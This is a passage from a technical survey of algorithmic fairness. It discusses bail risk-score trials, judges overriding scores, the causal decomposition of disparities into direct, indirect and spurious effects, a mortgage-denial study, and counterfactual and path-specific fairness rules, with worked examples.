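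Both figures are larger than the judges' 4.2 points on the same cases and at the same release rate. Fully delegating the decisions to either model would therefore probably have worsened this form of discrimination, although 4.2 is the lowest of several estimates for the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm can reduce racial disparities, but this result shows that one trained in the ordinary way on similar data may not.

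The gap arose mainly among defendants who would go on to commit misconduct. The published estimates imply that the first model recommended release for about 65 per cent of the white defendants in this group and 49 per cent of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so an auditor who looked only at them could have judged the model fair.

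Selective labels mattered less here than they might have. A naive calculation using only released defendants gave a gap 1.2 points smaller. A plausible reason is that New York's judges released most defendants, so far fewer outcomes were missing than would be in a court that jailed half of them.

The model's gap can also be repaired. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, measured how the inputs differed between people of different races with the same potential outcome, and removed those differences. On the New York data, this eliminated the discrimination and made the predictions more accurate. The 2022 paper simulated race-specific quotas on judges' release rates. Quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut the average disparity by 36 per cent, and quotas for every judge nearly eliminated it.

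All these results take misconduct as given, but misconduct includes new arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. Arnold and colleagues accept this, and say that even a judge with a Δ of zero may be acting on differences caused by discrimination elsewhere.

### A randomized trial of advice

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go home on a promise to return. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases, whereas court records show decisions only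 under whatever procedure the court was using. The first analysis, on preliminary data, found that showing the recommendation had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 first arrests to study whether the advice made decisions more accurate and whether the county would have done better to follow the score alone.

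| Judge's decision | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Without advice: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| With advice: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| With advice: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Advice raised agreement between judge and score from 70 to 76 per cent. The share of people who had to post cash barely rose, from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent, so the advice seems mostly to have changed which people had to post it.

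To find out whether these changes were improvements, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: signature bonds for people who then commit misconduct, and cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. The first kind appears in the records. The second is a missing outcome, but randomization makes it possible to measure the *change* in it. Both halves of the trial contain, on average, the same share of people who would cause no trouble. If the advice leads the judge to give signature bonds to ten more of them, it must have spared ten people needless bail. In symbols, with D = 1 for a signature bond,

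P(D_HM = 0, Y(1) = 0) − P(D_H = 0, Y(1) = 0) = P(D_H = 1, Y(1) = 0) − P(D_HM = 1, Y(1) = 0),

and the trial reveals both terms on the right. In the version published in 2025, which reports results for new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or for any group by race or sex.

The trial had no arm in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how full delegation would compare with the judge's decisions. The table shows why that range can still be useful. In 162 of the 948 cases with advice, the judge gave a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, and the outcomes are on record. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of those 162 people were arrested again. Following the score would have avoided 50 overly lenient decisions but added 112 demands for needless bail. In another 70 cases,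 the judge set cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done without bail. Depending on what they would have done, the score alone would have made anywhere from 8 fewer mistakes than the judge to 132 more, counting both lenient decisions and needless bail. Even if none of the 70 would have been arrested again, needless bail would have risen by 42 cases.

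The actual results had much the same pattern. The score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail, overall and for men and non-white arrestees in particular, while the differences in mistaken signature bonds were generally not significant. For non-white arrestees, the score's total error rate was also higher. Which arrangement is better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime, the judge alone does better. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio that the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

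The researchers also gave a language model, Llama 3, the facts used to calculate the score and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. In every group, it chose needless bail more often than the judge did. The test used old case files and a model that newer ones have long since overtaken, so it provides little evidence of what a current model would do. The same method could test a current model without putting any defendant at risk, because the researchers need only the model's answer for each file.

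The New York and Dane County studies made different comparisons, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail fixed, so their algorithm could reduce crime only by choosing better whom to jail. In Dane County, following the score would have meant requiring cash bail from about 36 per cent of people, compared with about 25 per cent under the judge. A more lenient cut-off would have reduced needless cash bail but increased mistaken signature bonds. The trial is therefore evidence against handing decisions to this score with this cut-off, but it doesn't establish that the judge was better at telling risky people from safe ones.

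The trial has other limits. The published results cover only about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled, and the researchers call them an illustration of the method. The definition of a mistake also doesn't account for what would have happened under cash bail. Some defendants pay and go home, and some would commit misconduct whether or not bail was set, so bail can count as correct in a case where it prevented nothing. Imai and colleagues separate the cases where bail would prevent misconduct from the others, a distinction that is also the basis for some fairness rules. Because a judge made every decision, the trial can't show how defendants and their lawyers would respond if there were no judge to persuade.

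### Unequal overriding

A fair score can still lead to unfair decisions if the person in charge overrides it more often for one group. For example, suppose two groups of 100 defendants, one white and one Black, have the same spread of risk, and the score recommends releasing 80 in each. If the judge rejects that advice for 4 of the 80 white defendants and 16 of the 80 Black defendants, and follows the score for everyone else, she releases 76 white defendants and 64 Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the score would miss this disparity.

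There is limited field evidence that people respond to advice differently depending on whom it concerns. In the Dane County trial, Imai and colleagues found preliminary signs that the advice made the judge less harsh towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men the score rated as risky. The advice appeared to widen an existing difference between the sexes and to have little effect on racial differences. The score doesn't use sex as an input, so inspecting its formula would not have revealed this effect.

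Differences *between* judges can have a similar effect. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 50 per cent. Albright's explanation is that releasing someone who is then arrested for a violent crime damages a judge's reputation less if an algorithm had recommended release. Judges also varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. If the judges who ignore lenient recommendations happen to work where more of the defendants are Black, Black defendants will benefit less from them, even if each judge treats all defendants alike.

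Overriding the score can also protect a group. Judges in Dane County who saw its recommendations rejected 48 per cent of those for cash bail but only 11 per cent of those for a signature bond. Since the score alone would have imposed so much needless bail on non-white arrestees, requiring judges to follow it would probably have hurt that group most. But the judges weren't clearly good at choosing which recommendations to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues again found no significant improvement from the advice when they separated cases where the score recommended cash bail from those where it didn't.

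Keeping a person in charge does not guarantee better decisions than the person or the system would make alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which pools the results of many experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. One alternative is to show the system's advice only where it helps. For Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that this would mean showing it only for people with relatively high risk scores and a warning for violence, and that it would lower the error rate by just one percentage point.

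A court can't rely on override rates to tell whether its judges override the algorithm's advice unequally, because a judge may have good reasons that are missing from the file. When a judge releases someone against the advice, the court can check the outcome. When a judge jails someone against the advice, there is usually no outcome to check, so a judge who does this wrongly and mostly to Black defendants leaves little evidence in her own cases. The court would have to compare her with more lenient judges who were assigned similar defendants by chance.

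## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

A court that finds a racial gap in release rates still needs to know what caused it. The judge or the software may respond to race itself, or to criminal records that are longer for Black defendants because police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Or the Black defendants may happen to be younger, in a court that treats youth as a sign of risk.

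Zhang and Bareinboim proved in 2018 that the gap in decision rates between two groups divides into direct, indirect and spurious effects, one for each of these routes. Plečko and Bareinboim developed this result into a general method for auditing decisions, which they set out in full in a 2024 monograph.

### Four groups of variables

The method starts from the standard fairness model, a causal graph that sorts what is known about a case into four groups: the protected attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the decision D. Arrows run from A and Z to both W and D, and from W to D. A two-headed arrow joins A and Z. For the COMPAS risk score, Plečko and Bareinboim treat race as the protected attribute, age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge as mediators.

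This template takes less knowledge to fill in than a full causal graph. An analyst has to decide whether race influences a defendant's prior offences, but not whether prior offences influence the charge. Plečko and Bareinboim proved that arrows between variables in the same group do not change the three effects.

The lender from the first section shows what the parts look like. Its score was income plus five points for a good postcode, which works out as

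S = 30 + 15Z + 6A + U_W.

White applicants average 46.5 points and Black applicants 34.5, a gap of 12. The direct effect is zero because the score doesn't use race. Six points are indirect, because race affects income and income affects the score. The other six are spurious, because living in the affluent district adds 15 points in total and white applicants are 40 percentage points more likely to live there. "Spurious" means only that race did not cause this part of the gap, which still leaves Black applicants with lower scores.

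### The formulas

Let A be 0 for the group with the lower rate of favorable decisions and 1 for the other. D(a) is the decision a person would get if their attribute were a, and W(a) is the mediators they would then have. The method also uses D(1, W(0)), the decision a person would get if the decision-maker treated them as a member of group 1 but they had the mediators they would have as a member of group 0. For a woman applying to university, this is the decision she would get if the staff took her for a man but she had applied to the department she would choose as a woman.

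The three effects are:

Direct: DE = P(D(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(0) = 1 | A = 0)

Indirect: IE = P(D(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0)

Spurious: SE = P(D(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(D(1) = 1 | A = 1)

and the observed disparity is

P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0) = DE − IE − SE.

The calculation moves from the women's admission rate to the men's in three steps. The first changes how staff treat the women who applied. The second changes the women's departments to those they would have chosen as men. The third accounts for any difference that remains between these women and the actual men, which must come from something that sex did not cause, such as a difference in age. IE and SE are subtracted because their formulas run in the opposite direction, from group 1 to group 0, so a negative indirect effect widens the gap.

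### Berkeley, worked through

The two models of Berkeley admissions from the first section, which Plečko and Bareinboim built, show how the formulas work. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let W be 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities. In the first model, the chances of applying to science and of getting in are

P(W = 1) = 0.5 + 0.2A

P(D = 1) = 0.1 + 0.7W.

Science departments admit 80 per cent of their applicants, and arts departments admit 10 per cent. Half the women apply to science, so 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 per cent of women get in. Among men, 70 per cent apply to science, so 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59 per cent get in, a gap of 14 points.

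Suppose the staff mistook every woman for a man, but the women's choices of department stayed the same. Their admission rate would still be 45 per cent, because the equation for admission has no term for sex, so DE is 0. If the women also chose departments as men do, 59 per cent would get in, so IE is 45 − 59 = −14 points. The model has no confounders, so SE is 0. The gap is therefore DE − IE − SE = 0 − (−14) − 0 = 14 points, all of it indirect.

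In the second model, staff favour men outright. A chance of admission of 0.45 + 0.14A, whatever the department, gives the same two admission rates, but now DE is 59 − 45 = 14 and IE is 0. (Plečko and Bareinboim use 0.1 + 0.14A, which gives the same gap but rates of 10 and 24 per cent, so an analyst who saw the rates themselves could tell their two models apart.)

| Admission rate | Wholly indirect model | Wholly direct model |
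|---|---|---|
| Women, all departments | 45% | 45% |
| Men, all departments | 59% | 59% |
| Women, science | 80% | 45% |
| Men, science | 80% | 59% |
| Women, arts | 10% | 45% |
| Men, arts | 10% | 59% |

Only the figures for each department differ.

The 14-point gap comes from the real admissions data, but the coefficients are illustrative, and many other sets would also reproduce the gap. If α is the bonus for being a man, λ the extra chance that a man applies to science, and β the advantage of applying to science, the gap is α + λβ. A university could mark men down by 6 points and still have a 14-point gap in their favour if λβ were 20 points.

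### Computing the effects from records

Nobody can observe a woman whom the staff take for a man and who chose her department as a woman. If the standard fairness model is right, however, an analyst can compute all three effects from ordinary records. In the form that Plečko and Bareinboim derive, with the sums running over all values z and w of the confounders and mediators,

DE = Σ [P(D = 1 | A = 1, z, w) − P(D = 1 | A = 0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0)

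IE = Σ P(D = 1 | A = 1, z, w) × [P(w | A = 0, z) − P(w | A = 1, z)] × P(z | A = 0)

SE = Σ P(D = 1 | A = 1, z) × [P(z | A = 0) − P(z | A = 1)].

The direct effect thus compares the admission rates of men and women of the same age in the same department, averaged over the women's ages and departments. The indirect effect applies men's admission rates to the departments that women choose and to those that men of the same age choose, and compares the results.

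These formulas assume that the protected attribute does not cause the confounders, and that no unrecorded factor influences more than one of the groups of variables, apart from those represented by the two-headed arrow. For example, if better schools led pupils both to choose science and to do well at interview, the comparison within departments would be misleading. The records must also contain people from both groups with each relevant combination of characteristics. If a bank has never had a white applicant on a very low income, it cannot learn how it would have treated one.

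The direct effect is the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediators in the data. If admissions staff also considered applicants' school subjects but nobody recorded them, any effect of sex through school subjects would count as direct.

The size of each part can also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose men and women choose departments as before and arts departments admit 10 per cent of everyone, but science departments admit 60 per cent of women and 80 per cent of men. Overall, 35 per cent of women and 59 per cent of men get in, a gap of 24 points. Changing the women's treatment first and their departments second gives a direct part of 10 points and an indirect part of 14. In the reverse order, the direct part is 14 and the indirect part is 10. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders, which gives 12 points for each part. The average is a convention,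 because four of the 24 points arise only when sex and department act together, and no data could show that they belong to one or the other.

An average can also hide discrimination. In an example adapted from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company favours men by 20 points among applicants under 40 and favours women by 20 points among older ones. If half of all applicants are under 40, the direct effect averaged over all applicants is zero. The formula above averages over women only, so if 60 per cent of the women are under 40, it gives 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points, enough to suggest a problem. Analysing the younger applicants separately shows the full 20-point gap.

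### Risk scores and pay

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, non-white people were 9 percentage points more likely than white people to be classified as high-risk. Plečko and Bareinboim use this gap to illustrate the three parts. The spurious part comes from differences in age and sex between the groups, and the indirect part comes from differences in offence records and charges. The direct part is any difference in scores that remains between people who match on all of these. Their test of the score, described earlier, found that the direct part did exist.

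In *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan splits a different gap in the same data into these three parts. Mahajan fitted a simple statistical model to predict reoffending, and it labelled Black people high-risk 32.6 points more often than white people. Of that gap, 15.4 points were direct, about 10 were spurious and 7.1 were indirect. The figures describe Mahajan's own model, so they can't show how the commercial score treats race. They also compare Black people with white people, whereas the 9-point figure covers everyone who is not white.

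Mahajan also splits the gap in false positive rates, the difference in how often the model labels people high-risk when they do not go on to reoffend. Mahajan attributes 29.7 points of this 41-point gap to direct discrimination. This result is less convincing. The method can't separate the effects on error rates when mediators are present, so Mahajan refitted the model without them. A model without access to criminal records may use race as a substitute for them, and the calculation would then count the effect of those records as direct.

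The method also works for salaries, with averages in place of probabilities. In 2018 US census data on government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim treated age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and work-related information as mediators. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980, an indirect effect of $5,126 and a spurious effect of −$1,675, each with a margin of error of roughly $1,000. These add up to $13,431, close to the whole gap. The formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the published spurious figure seems to have its sign already reversed. If so, differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrowed the gap.

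### A mortgage study from 2026

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applied a related method to 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022, taken from the records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders denied 17.0 per cent of the 6,744 Black applicants and 9.5 per cent of the 82,721 white applicants. The mediators were income, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The study adjusted for the income and racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood, so its estimates have no separate spurious part.

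Here the direct effect is the difference in denial rates that would remain if Black and white applicants in similar neighbourhoods all had finances drawn at random from those of white applicants there. The estimated total effect of race, from a sample of 30,000 applications, was 7.9 points, slightly more than the raw gap of 7.5. About 1.9 points were direct and 6.1 indirect. Rajamanickam divides the indirect part into 2.4 points through the debt ratio, 1.6 through credit scores, 1.4 through income and 0.7 through the size of the loan relative to the property. On these figures, a lender that stopped using race would still have about three-quarters of the gap.

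The study also used SHAP, a popular tool that attributes a share of a model's prediction to each input. SHAP attributed only 0.8 points to race, but it could not show how much of the share attributed to debt or income reflected the earlier influence of race on people's finances.

The split is less certain than it looks. The uncertainty range for the direct effect is 0.1 to 3.6 points, which barely excludes zero. By the study's calculation, an unrecorded variable could explain the whole direct effect if it was associated with both race and denial by a factor of 1.68. Savings might be one such variable.

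Credit scores are a more serious problem, because the public records do not contain them. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for applicants who got loans, and from the lender's stated reasons for applicants who did not. The mediator therefore depends partly on the decision it is supposed to explain. If a lender turned down a Black applicant because of race and wrote "credit history" on the form, the analysis would record a low credit score and count the denial as indirect. Charging Black borrowers higher rates would also make their credit look worse. Errors of this kind would enlarge the indirect effect, whereas Rajamanickam expects errors in the credit scores to shrink it.

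Rajamanickam's proof also has a gap. It equates the denial rate that would follow from giving applicants a certain income with the denial rate among people who already have that income. The two are equal only if no unrecorded factor influences both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but Rajamanickam claims that the method works even when such factors exist. The claim that direct discrimination accounts for *at least* 1.9 points relies on the same step. A safer reading is that, for one type of loan in one state and one year, most of the disparity disappears among applicants with similar recorded finances.

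Software has made such analyses easy to run. Plečko and Bareinboim provide an R package, faircause, with worked code for the COMPAS, census and admissions examples and instructions for using it from Python. Mahajan and Rajamanickam each offer a Python library, and the whole mortgage analysis takes under a minute on a laptop. But a program will produce a split for almost any sorting of the variables, right or wrong. One limitation Mahajan lists is the lack of methods for rejecting a false graph when analysts propose competing ones.

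### From effects to legal claims

Plečko and Bareinboim propose a procedure for turning these effects into evidence of discrimination. An analyst first estimates the direct effect. If it differs from zero by more than chance would explain, that is evidence of disparate treatment. If it doesn't, the analyst repeats the test within subgroups, such as age bands, in case opposite effects have cancelled out. To test for disparate impact, the analyst needs a list of the variables whose influence can be justified by business necessity. An indirect effect is evidence of disparate impact unless the mediators are on the list, and a spurious effect is evidence of it unless the confounders are. In the Berkeley model, where the effect is wholly indirect, the university passes the test for disparate treatment, but it passes the one for disparate impact only if choice of department is on the list.

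This version treats either all the mediators as justified or none of them. A lender that could justify using income but not another mediator would need path-specific effects, which measure the effect along individual causal paths.

Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that hands its salary decisions to software, and a court that forbids any direct effect of sex on salaries. The court accepts job qualifications as a reason for unequal pay, but requires the indirect effect of sex on the new salaries to equal its indirect effect on the old ones. This is close to the "weak" business necessity described earlier, which lets software pass on an existing gap but not widen it.

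The rule also puts two rival fairness criteria on one scale. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that a system satisfies demographic parity if the court excuses nothing, and calibration if it excuses everything. Choosing between the criteria then means deciding which reasons for a gap are legitimate. The rule's weak point is its benchmark, because if the company used to overpay for qualifications that mostly men had, the rule would preserve the overpayment.

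The legal categories correspond only loosely to the three effects. Rajamanickam describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination and equates it with the direct effect, but a direct effect can appear without intent because the data omit a mediator. Conversely, a lender might choose its postcodes to keep Black applicants out, which would be intentional discrimination but would show up as a spurious effect.

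The law also requires a different causal link. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to connect the disparity to the defendant's policy, but they do not have to show that race caused it. Abolishing the invented lender's postcode bonus would remove 2 points from the racial gap in scores, so the policy causes that part of the gap, even though the decomposition classifies it as "spurious".

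The size of an indirect effect also does not show who is responsible for it. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest that society, rather than the university, may be to blame for steering women away from some departments. In their model, however, the gap also depends on the difference between the departments' admission rates, which the university influences when it decides how many places each department has. If science and arts departments admitted the same share of applicants, the gap would vanish even if women applied to the same departments as before.

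The decomposition can show that 2.4 points of a gap run through debt ratios, but it can't answer the factual questions that business necessity raises. As Rajamanickam acknowledges, a lender that relies on debt ratios must show that they predict repayment and that no less discriminatory alternative would work.

### The Fair Prediction Theorem

Many methods for building fairer software train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping the gap between groups at zero. That gap combines direct, indirect and spurious effects, so it can be zero because the effects cancel out. The Fair Prediction Theorem of Plečko and Bareinboim shows that models trained this way almost always reach a zero gap through such cancellation.

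The theorem concerns linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with the strength of each arrow drawn at random between −1 and 1. It considers the linear predictor with the smallest average squared error among those with no gap between groups. The probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all exactly zero is zero.

For example, suppose the lender's score is the most accurate available and the two groups are equally large. Removing its 12-point gap with the least squared error means taking 6 points from every white applicant and giving 6 to every Black applicant. This adjustment makes a score that ignored race use it for every applicant, which creates a direct effect of 12 points in the opposite direction. The new effect offsets the indirect and spurious parts, which still contribute 6 points each.

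The same thing happens in every model the theorem covers. With squared error and linear effects, the best repair shifts each group's scores by a constant and leaves the weights on all other inputs unchanged, so the indirect and spurious effects don't change. All three effects can be zero after the repair only if the indirect and spurious effects were already zero, which is almost never true in a model with randomly drawn arrows.

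Taking race out of the inputs doesn't solve the problem. The lender could close the gap with the score W − 25Z, which subtracts 25 points from everyone in the affluent district, including Black applicants. The indirect effect would still favour white applicants by 6 points, and the spurious effect would now favour Black applicants by 6.

The theorem does not establish how large the leftover effects are. According to its second part, there is a tolerance within which at most a quarter of the randomly drawn models keep all three effects, but this tolerance could be small. Real decisions are also not random draws, and Plečko and Bareinboim only conjecture that the result extends beyond linear models.

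Plečko and Bareinboim support the conjecture with an experiment on the COMPAS data. They tested an ordinary model and three standard repairs: giving some training cases more weight, adding a fairness constraint during training, and adjusting the decisions afterwards with a different cut-off for each race. All three repairs reduced the racial gap substantially, but none removed all its causal parts. Even erasing every statistical trace of the protected attribute from the data may not be enough. In a hiring example they constructed, altering one sex's test scores and hiring results until they match the other's leaves an indirect effect of 12.5 points.

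They propose constraining each effect separately during training and dropping the constraint for any effect that business necessity excuses. Applying all the constraints can leave a score with no inputs. For the invented lender, a linear score with no direct, indirect or spurious effect would have to ignore both income and postcode. If a court excused the indirect effect through income, the lender could use W − 10Z. That score compares applicants with others in their own district and leaves a racial gap of 6 points. It also gives a resident of the affluent district 10 points less than someone with the same income who lives elsewhere.

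## Rules that forbid a protected attribute to influence the decision

Limits on direct, indirect and spurious effects apply to averages, so a lender can stay within them while race still determines the outcome of individual applications. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a rule for individuals in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A prediction or decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group.

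### Counterfactual fairness

Let S(a) be the score a person would get if their attribute were a. The rule is

P(S(a) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S(a′) = s | X = x, A = a)

for every score s and every other group a′. Both sides describe the same people, those who have features x and really belong to group a. The left side gives the scores they get. The right side gives the scores they would get as members of a′, after changing everything about them that group membership causes. The rule uses probabilities because a person's features rarely reveal all their background factors.

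The invented lender breaks this rule. Its Black applicant with an income of $42,000 scored 47. If she had been white, local employers would have paid her $6,000 more, and she would therefore have scored 53.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a score is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. Changing a person's race in the model does not change those variables, so the score stays the same. For the lender, the variables are postcode and the background factor U_W. The lender can still use income if it removes the part caused by race. The score W − 6A + 5Z does this by taking 6 points from every white applicant. The woman above then scores 47 whatever her race.

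Kusner and colleagues give an algorithm, FairLearning, that builds such scores from data and a given causal model. For each person in the training data, it draws several values of U from the distribution that the model implies for someone with that person's features and group. It then trains an ordinary predictor of Y on those values and on any observed variables that the attribute doesn't influence. For a new applicant, it draws values of U in the same way and averages the predictions.

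The assumptions an analyst must make depend on the predictor's inputs. At what the paper calls Level 1, the predictor uses only observed variables that race does not influence. Choosing them requires knowing little more than the order of causes, but such variables are scarce. At Level 2, the analyst posits a hidden trait, such as a student's knowledge, and infers it from the marks it partly determines. At Level 3, the analyst writes full equations, typically with an added error term for each variable, and treats the errors as the person's own contribution. This approach extracts the most information but requires the strongest assumptions.

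A forecast can break the rule even if it is right about every borrower. If prejudiced employers make Black borrowers more likely to lose their jobs and default, an accurate forecast of default depends on race. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence and aim to predict only the part of the outcome that race did not cause. They concede that a business may fail after a fair loan if customers avoid it because of who owns it.

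### The red car

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model can make the model unfair, as an example from Kusner and colleagues shows. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Members of one group, A = 1, are fonder of red cars, but no more likely to crash. Aggressive drivers in both groups also prefer red cars, and they do crash more. Let X be the redness of the car, U aggression and Y accident risk, with

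X = A + U and Y = U.

Suppose that A and U are each 0 or 1 and that all four combinations are equally common.

Two drivers have cars with X = 1. One is a calm driver from the group that likes red (A = 1, U = 0), and the other is an aggressive driver from the other group (A = 0, U = 1). An insurer that ignores A can't tell them apart. Half of all drivers with X = 1 are aggressive, so its best estimate of the risk is 0.5 for both. Across all drivers, it predicts an average risk of 0.75 for the group that likes red and 0.25 for the other group, although the true average is 0.5 in both.

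An insurer that uses A can calculate U as X − A, so it predicts a risk of 0 for her and 1 for him. If she had belonged to the other group, her car would have had a redness of 0 and her predicted risk would still have been 0. The insurer that ignores A would have lowered its estimate for her from 0.5 to 0, so it breaks the rule.

Kusner and colleagues prove that in any linear model with this graph, an ordinary regression on X and A is counterfactually fair and a regression on X alone is not. But adding A makes the regression fair only because group membership has no effect on accidents. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests from race and neighbourhood. Segregation ties race to neighbourhood, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. The most accurate prediction therefore depends on race, and to be counterfactually fair the city would have to build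 its prediction from U alone.

The fair insurer could fail a common kind of audit. An auditor who compared drivers with equally red cars would find that those with A = 0 pay more. Subtracting A creates a direct effect that exactly offsets the effect through the car, and under Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure this direct effect would be evidence of disparate treatment. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, rejects this kind of criticism in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. He argues that a prediction isn't discriminatory just because its formula contains A, since A serves only to recover U. This defence depends on the insurer having the right equation for X. If the true relationship were X = 0.5A + U, the insurer would subtract too much and underestimate the risk of every driver with A = 1 by half a point.

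### The law-school test

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict each student's average first-year mark from earlier college grades, the law-school entrance exam, race and sex. They assumed that race and sex influence both the grades and the exam result, so a Level 1 model had no inputs it could use. The Level 2 model inferred each student's "knowledge", a hidden trait assumed to be independent of race and sex. The Level 3 model predicted each student's grades and exam result from race and sex alone, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the differences.

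| Model | Inputs | Error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, exam, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades and exam | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Grades and exam after the subtraction | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full model's. To check the full and unaware models for fairness, the researchers simulated students from the fitted Level 2 model and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, but it shifted the unaware model's less. Changing sex made little difference, because the link between sex and marks in the fitted model was weak.

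These simulations assume that the Level 2 model is true. The test therefore gives a fair idea of how much the rule reduces accuracy, but no evidence that "knowledge" is free of the influence of race.

The survey also covered only people who had got into law school. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, whose objection Silva discusses, imagine an applicant whose disability halves the hours they can study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional, but a model that compares them with other disabled applicants may rate them as average. Silva replies that the model can include the assumption that nobody would do worse without the disability. A disabled applicant then gets a prediction at least as high as that of a non-disabled applicant with the same marks. This is correct, but it doesn't settle how much higher the prediction should be. If only people with marks above 60 apply, both groups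 of applicants may average a little over 60, and a model fitted to them will estimate that the disability hardly lowers marks.

### Rules that forbid only some routes

Counterfactual fairness forbids any influence of the protected attribute on the decision. A university that followed it would have to undo the effect of sex on applicants' choice of department, even though many people would consider that effect acceptable. Other rules therefore forbid only some of the causal paths from the attribute to the decision.

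Kilbertus and colleagues describe two such rules, which start from opposite presumptions. The sceptical rule forbids unresolved discrimination, which occurs when a causal path runs from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If choice of department is resolving, the Berkeley model in which staff ignore sex satisfies the rule, and the model in which they favour men violates it.

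The benevolent rule accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name. To rule out proxy discrimination, the chance of each decision must stay the same when someone intervenes to change the proxy. With N for the name,

P(D = 1 | do(N = n)) = P(D = 1 | do(N = n′)).

Suppose recruiters call back people with typically white names (N = 1) more often, so these people gain more experience. An applicant's experience in years is W = 5 + 3A + 2N + U_W. An employer who deletes names from its data still rewards the two extra years that come from having a white-sounding name. The employer can remove this advantage by scoring applicants on W − 2N, but it needs to know their names to do so. The score still includes the three years that race (A) adds by other routes, because the benevolent rule permits them.

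The employer also needs to know the causal effect of the name, which a simple comparison of experience would overstate. If 80 per cent of people with typically white names are white, compared with 20 per cent of people with other names, the difference in experience is 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 years, and subtracting 3.8 years instead of 2 would overcorrect. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the sceptical rule has a similar requirement. A model that can't use the protected attribute often has to drop a feature, which also loses the legitimate information it carries.

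Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, model redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain districts. In their model, race affects the loan decision directly, through postcode and through income. They treat the path through postcode as indirect discrimination, and the path through income as explainable because lenders have good reason to consider income. They measure the effect along each set of paths with a path-specific effect, which is the change in the approval rate when race changes along those paths only.

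They tested the method on data from two censuses, treating marital status as the unjustified variable and an effect above 5 percentage points as discrimination. In the American data, sex affected the chance of having a high income by 2.5 points directly and 17.5 points through marital status. In the Dutch data, its effect on occupation was 22 points directly and 0.1 points through marital status. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the same data, so these figures are only as reliable as those graphs.

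Zhang and colleagues then repaired the American data by making the smallest changes to the recorded incomes that brought both effects below 5 points. In models trained on the repaired data, the effect through marital status was about 4 points and accuracy was about 80.5 per cent. A competing method altered the other features to hide each person's sex. The training data it produced passed the test, but models trained on that data still showed an effect of about 17 points, with accuracy about one percentage point higher.

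### Passing a change along one path

A small change to the lender's model shows how to compute a path-specific effect. Suppose that estate agents steer Black buyers away from the affluent district, so that race influences postcode. Race now reaches the score by three routes:

race → income → score

race → postcode → score

race → postcode → income → score

The procedure in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) works through the variables in causal order, applying the effect of the counterfactual race along the chosen paths and of the person's actual race along all the others.

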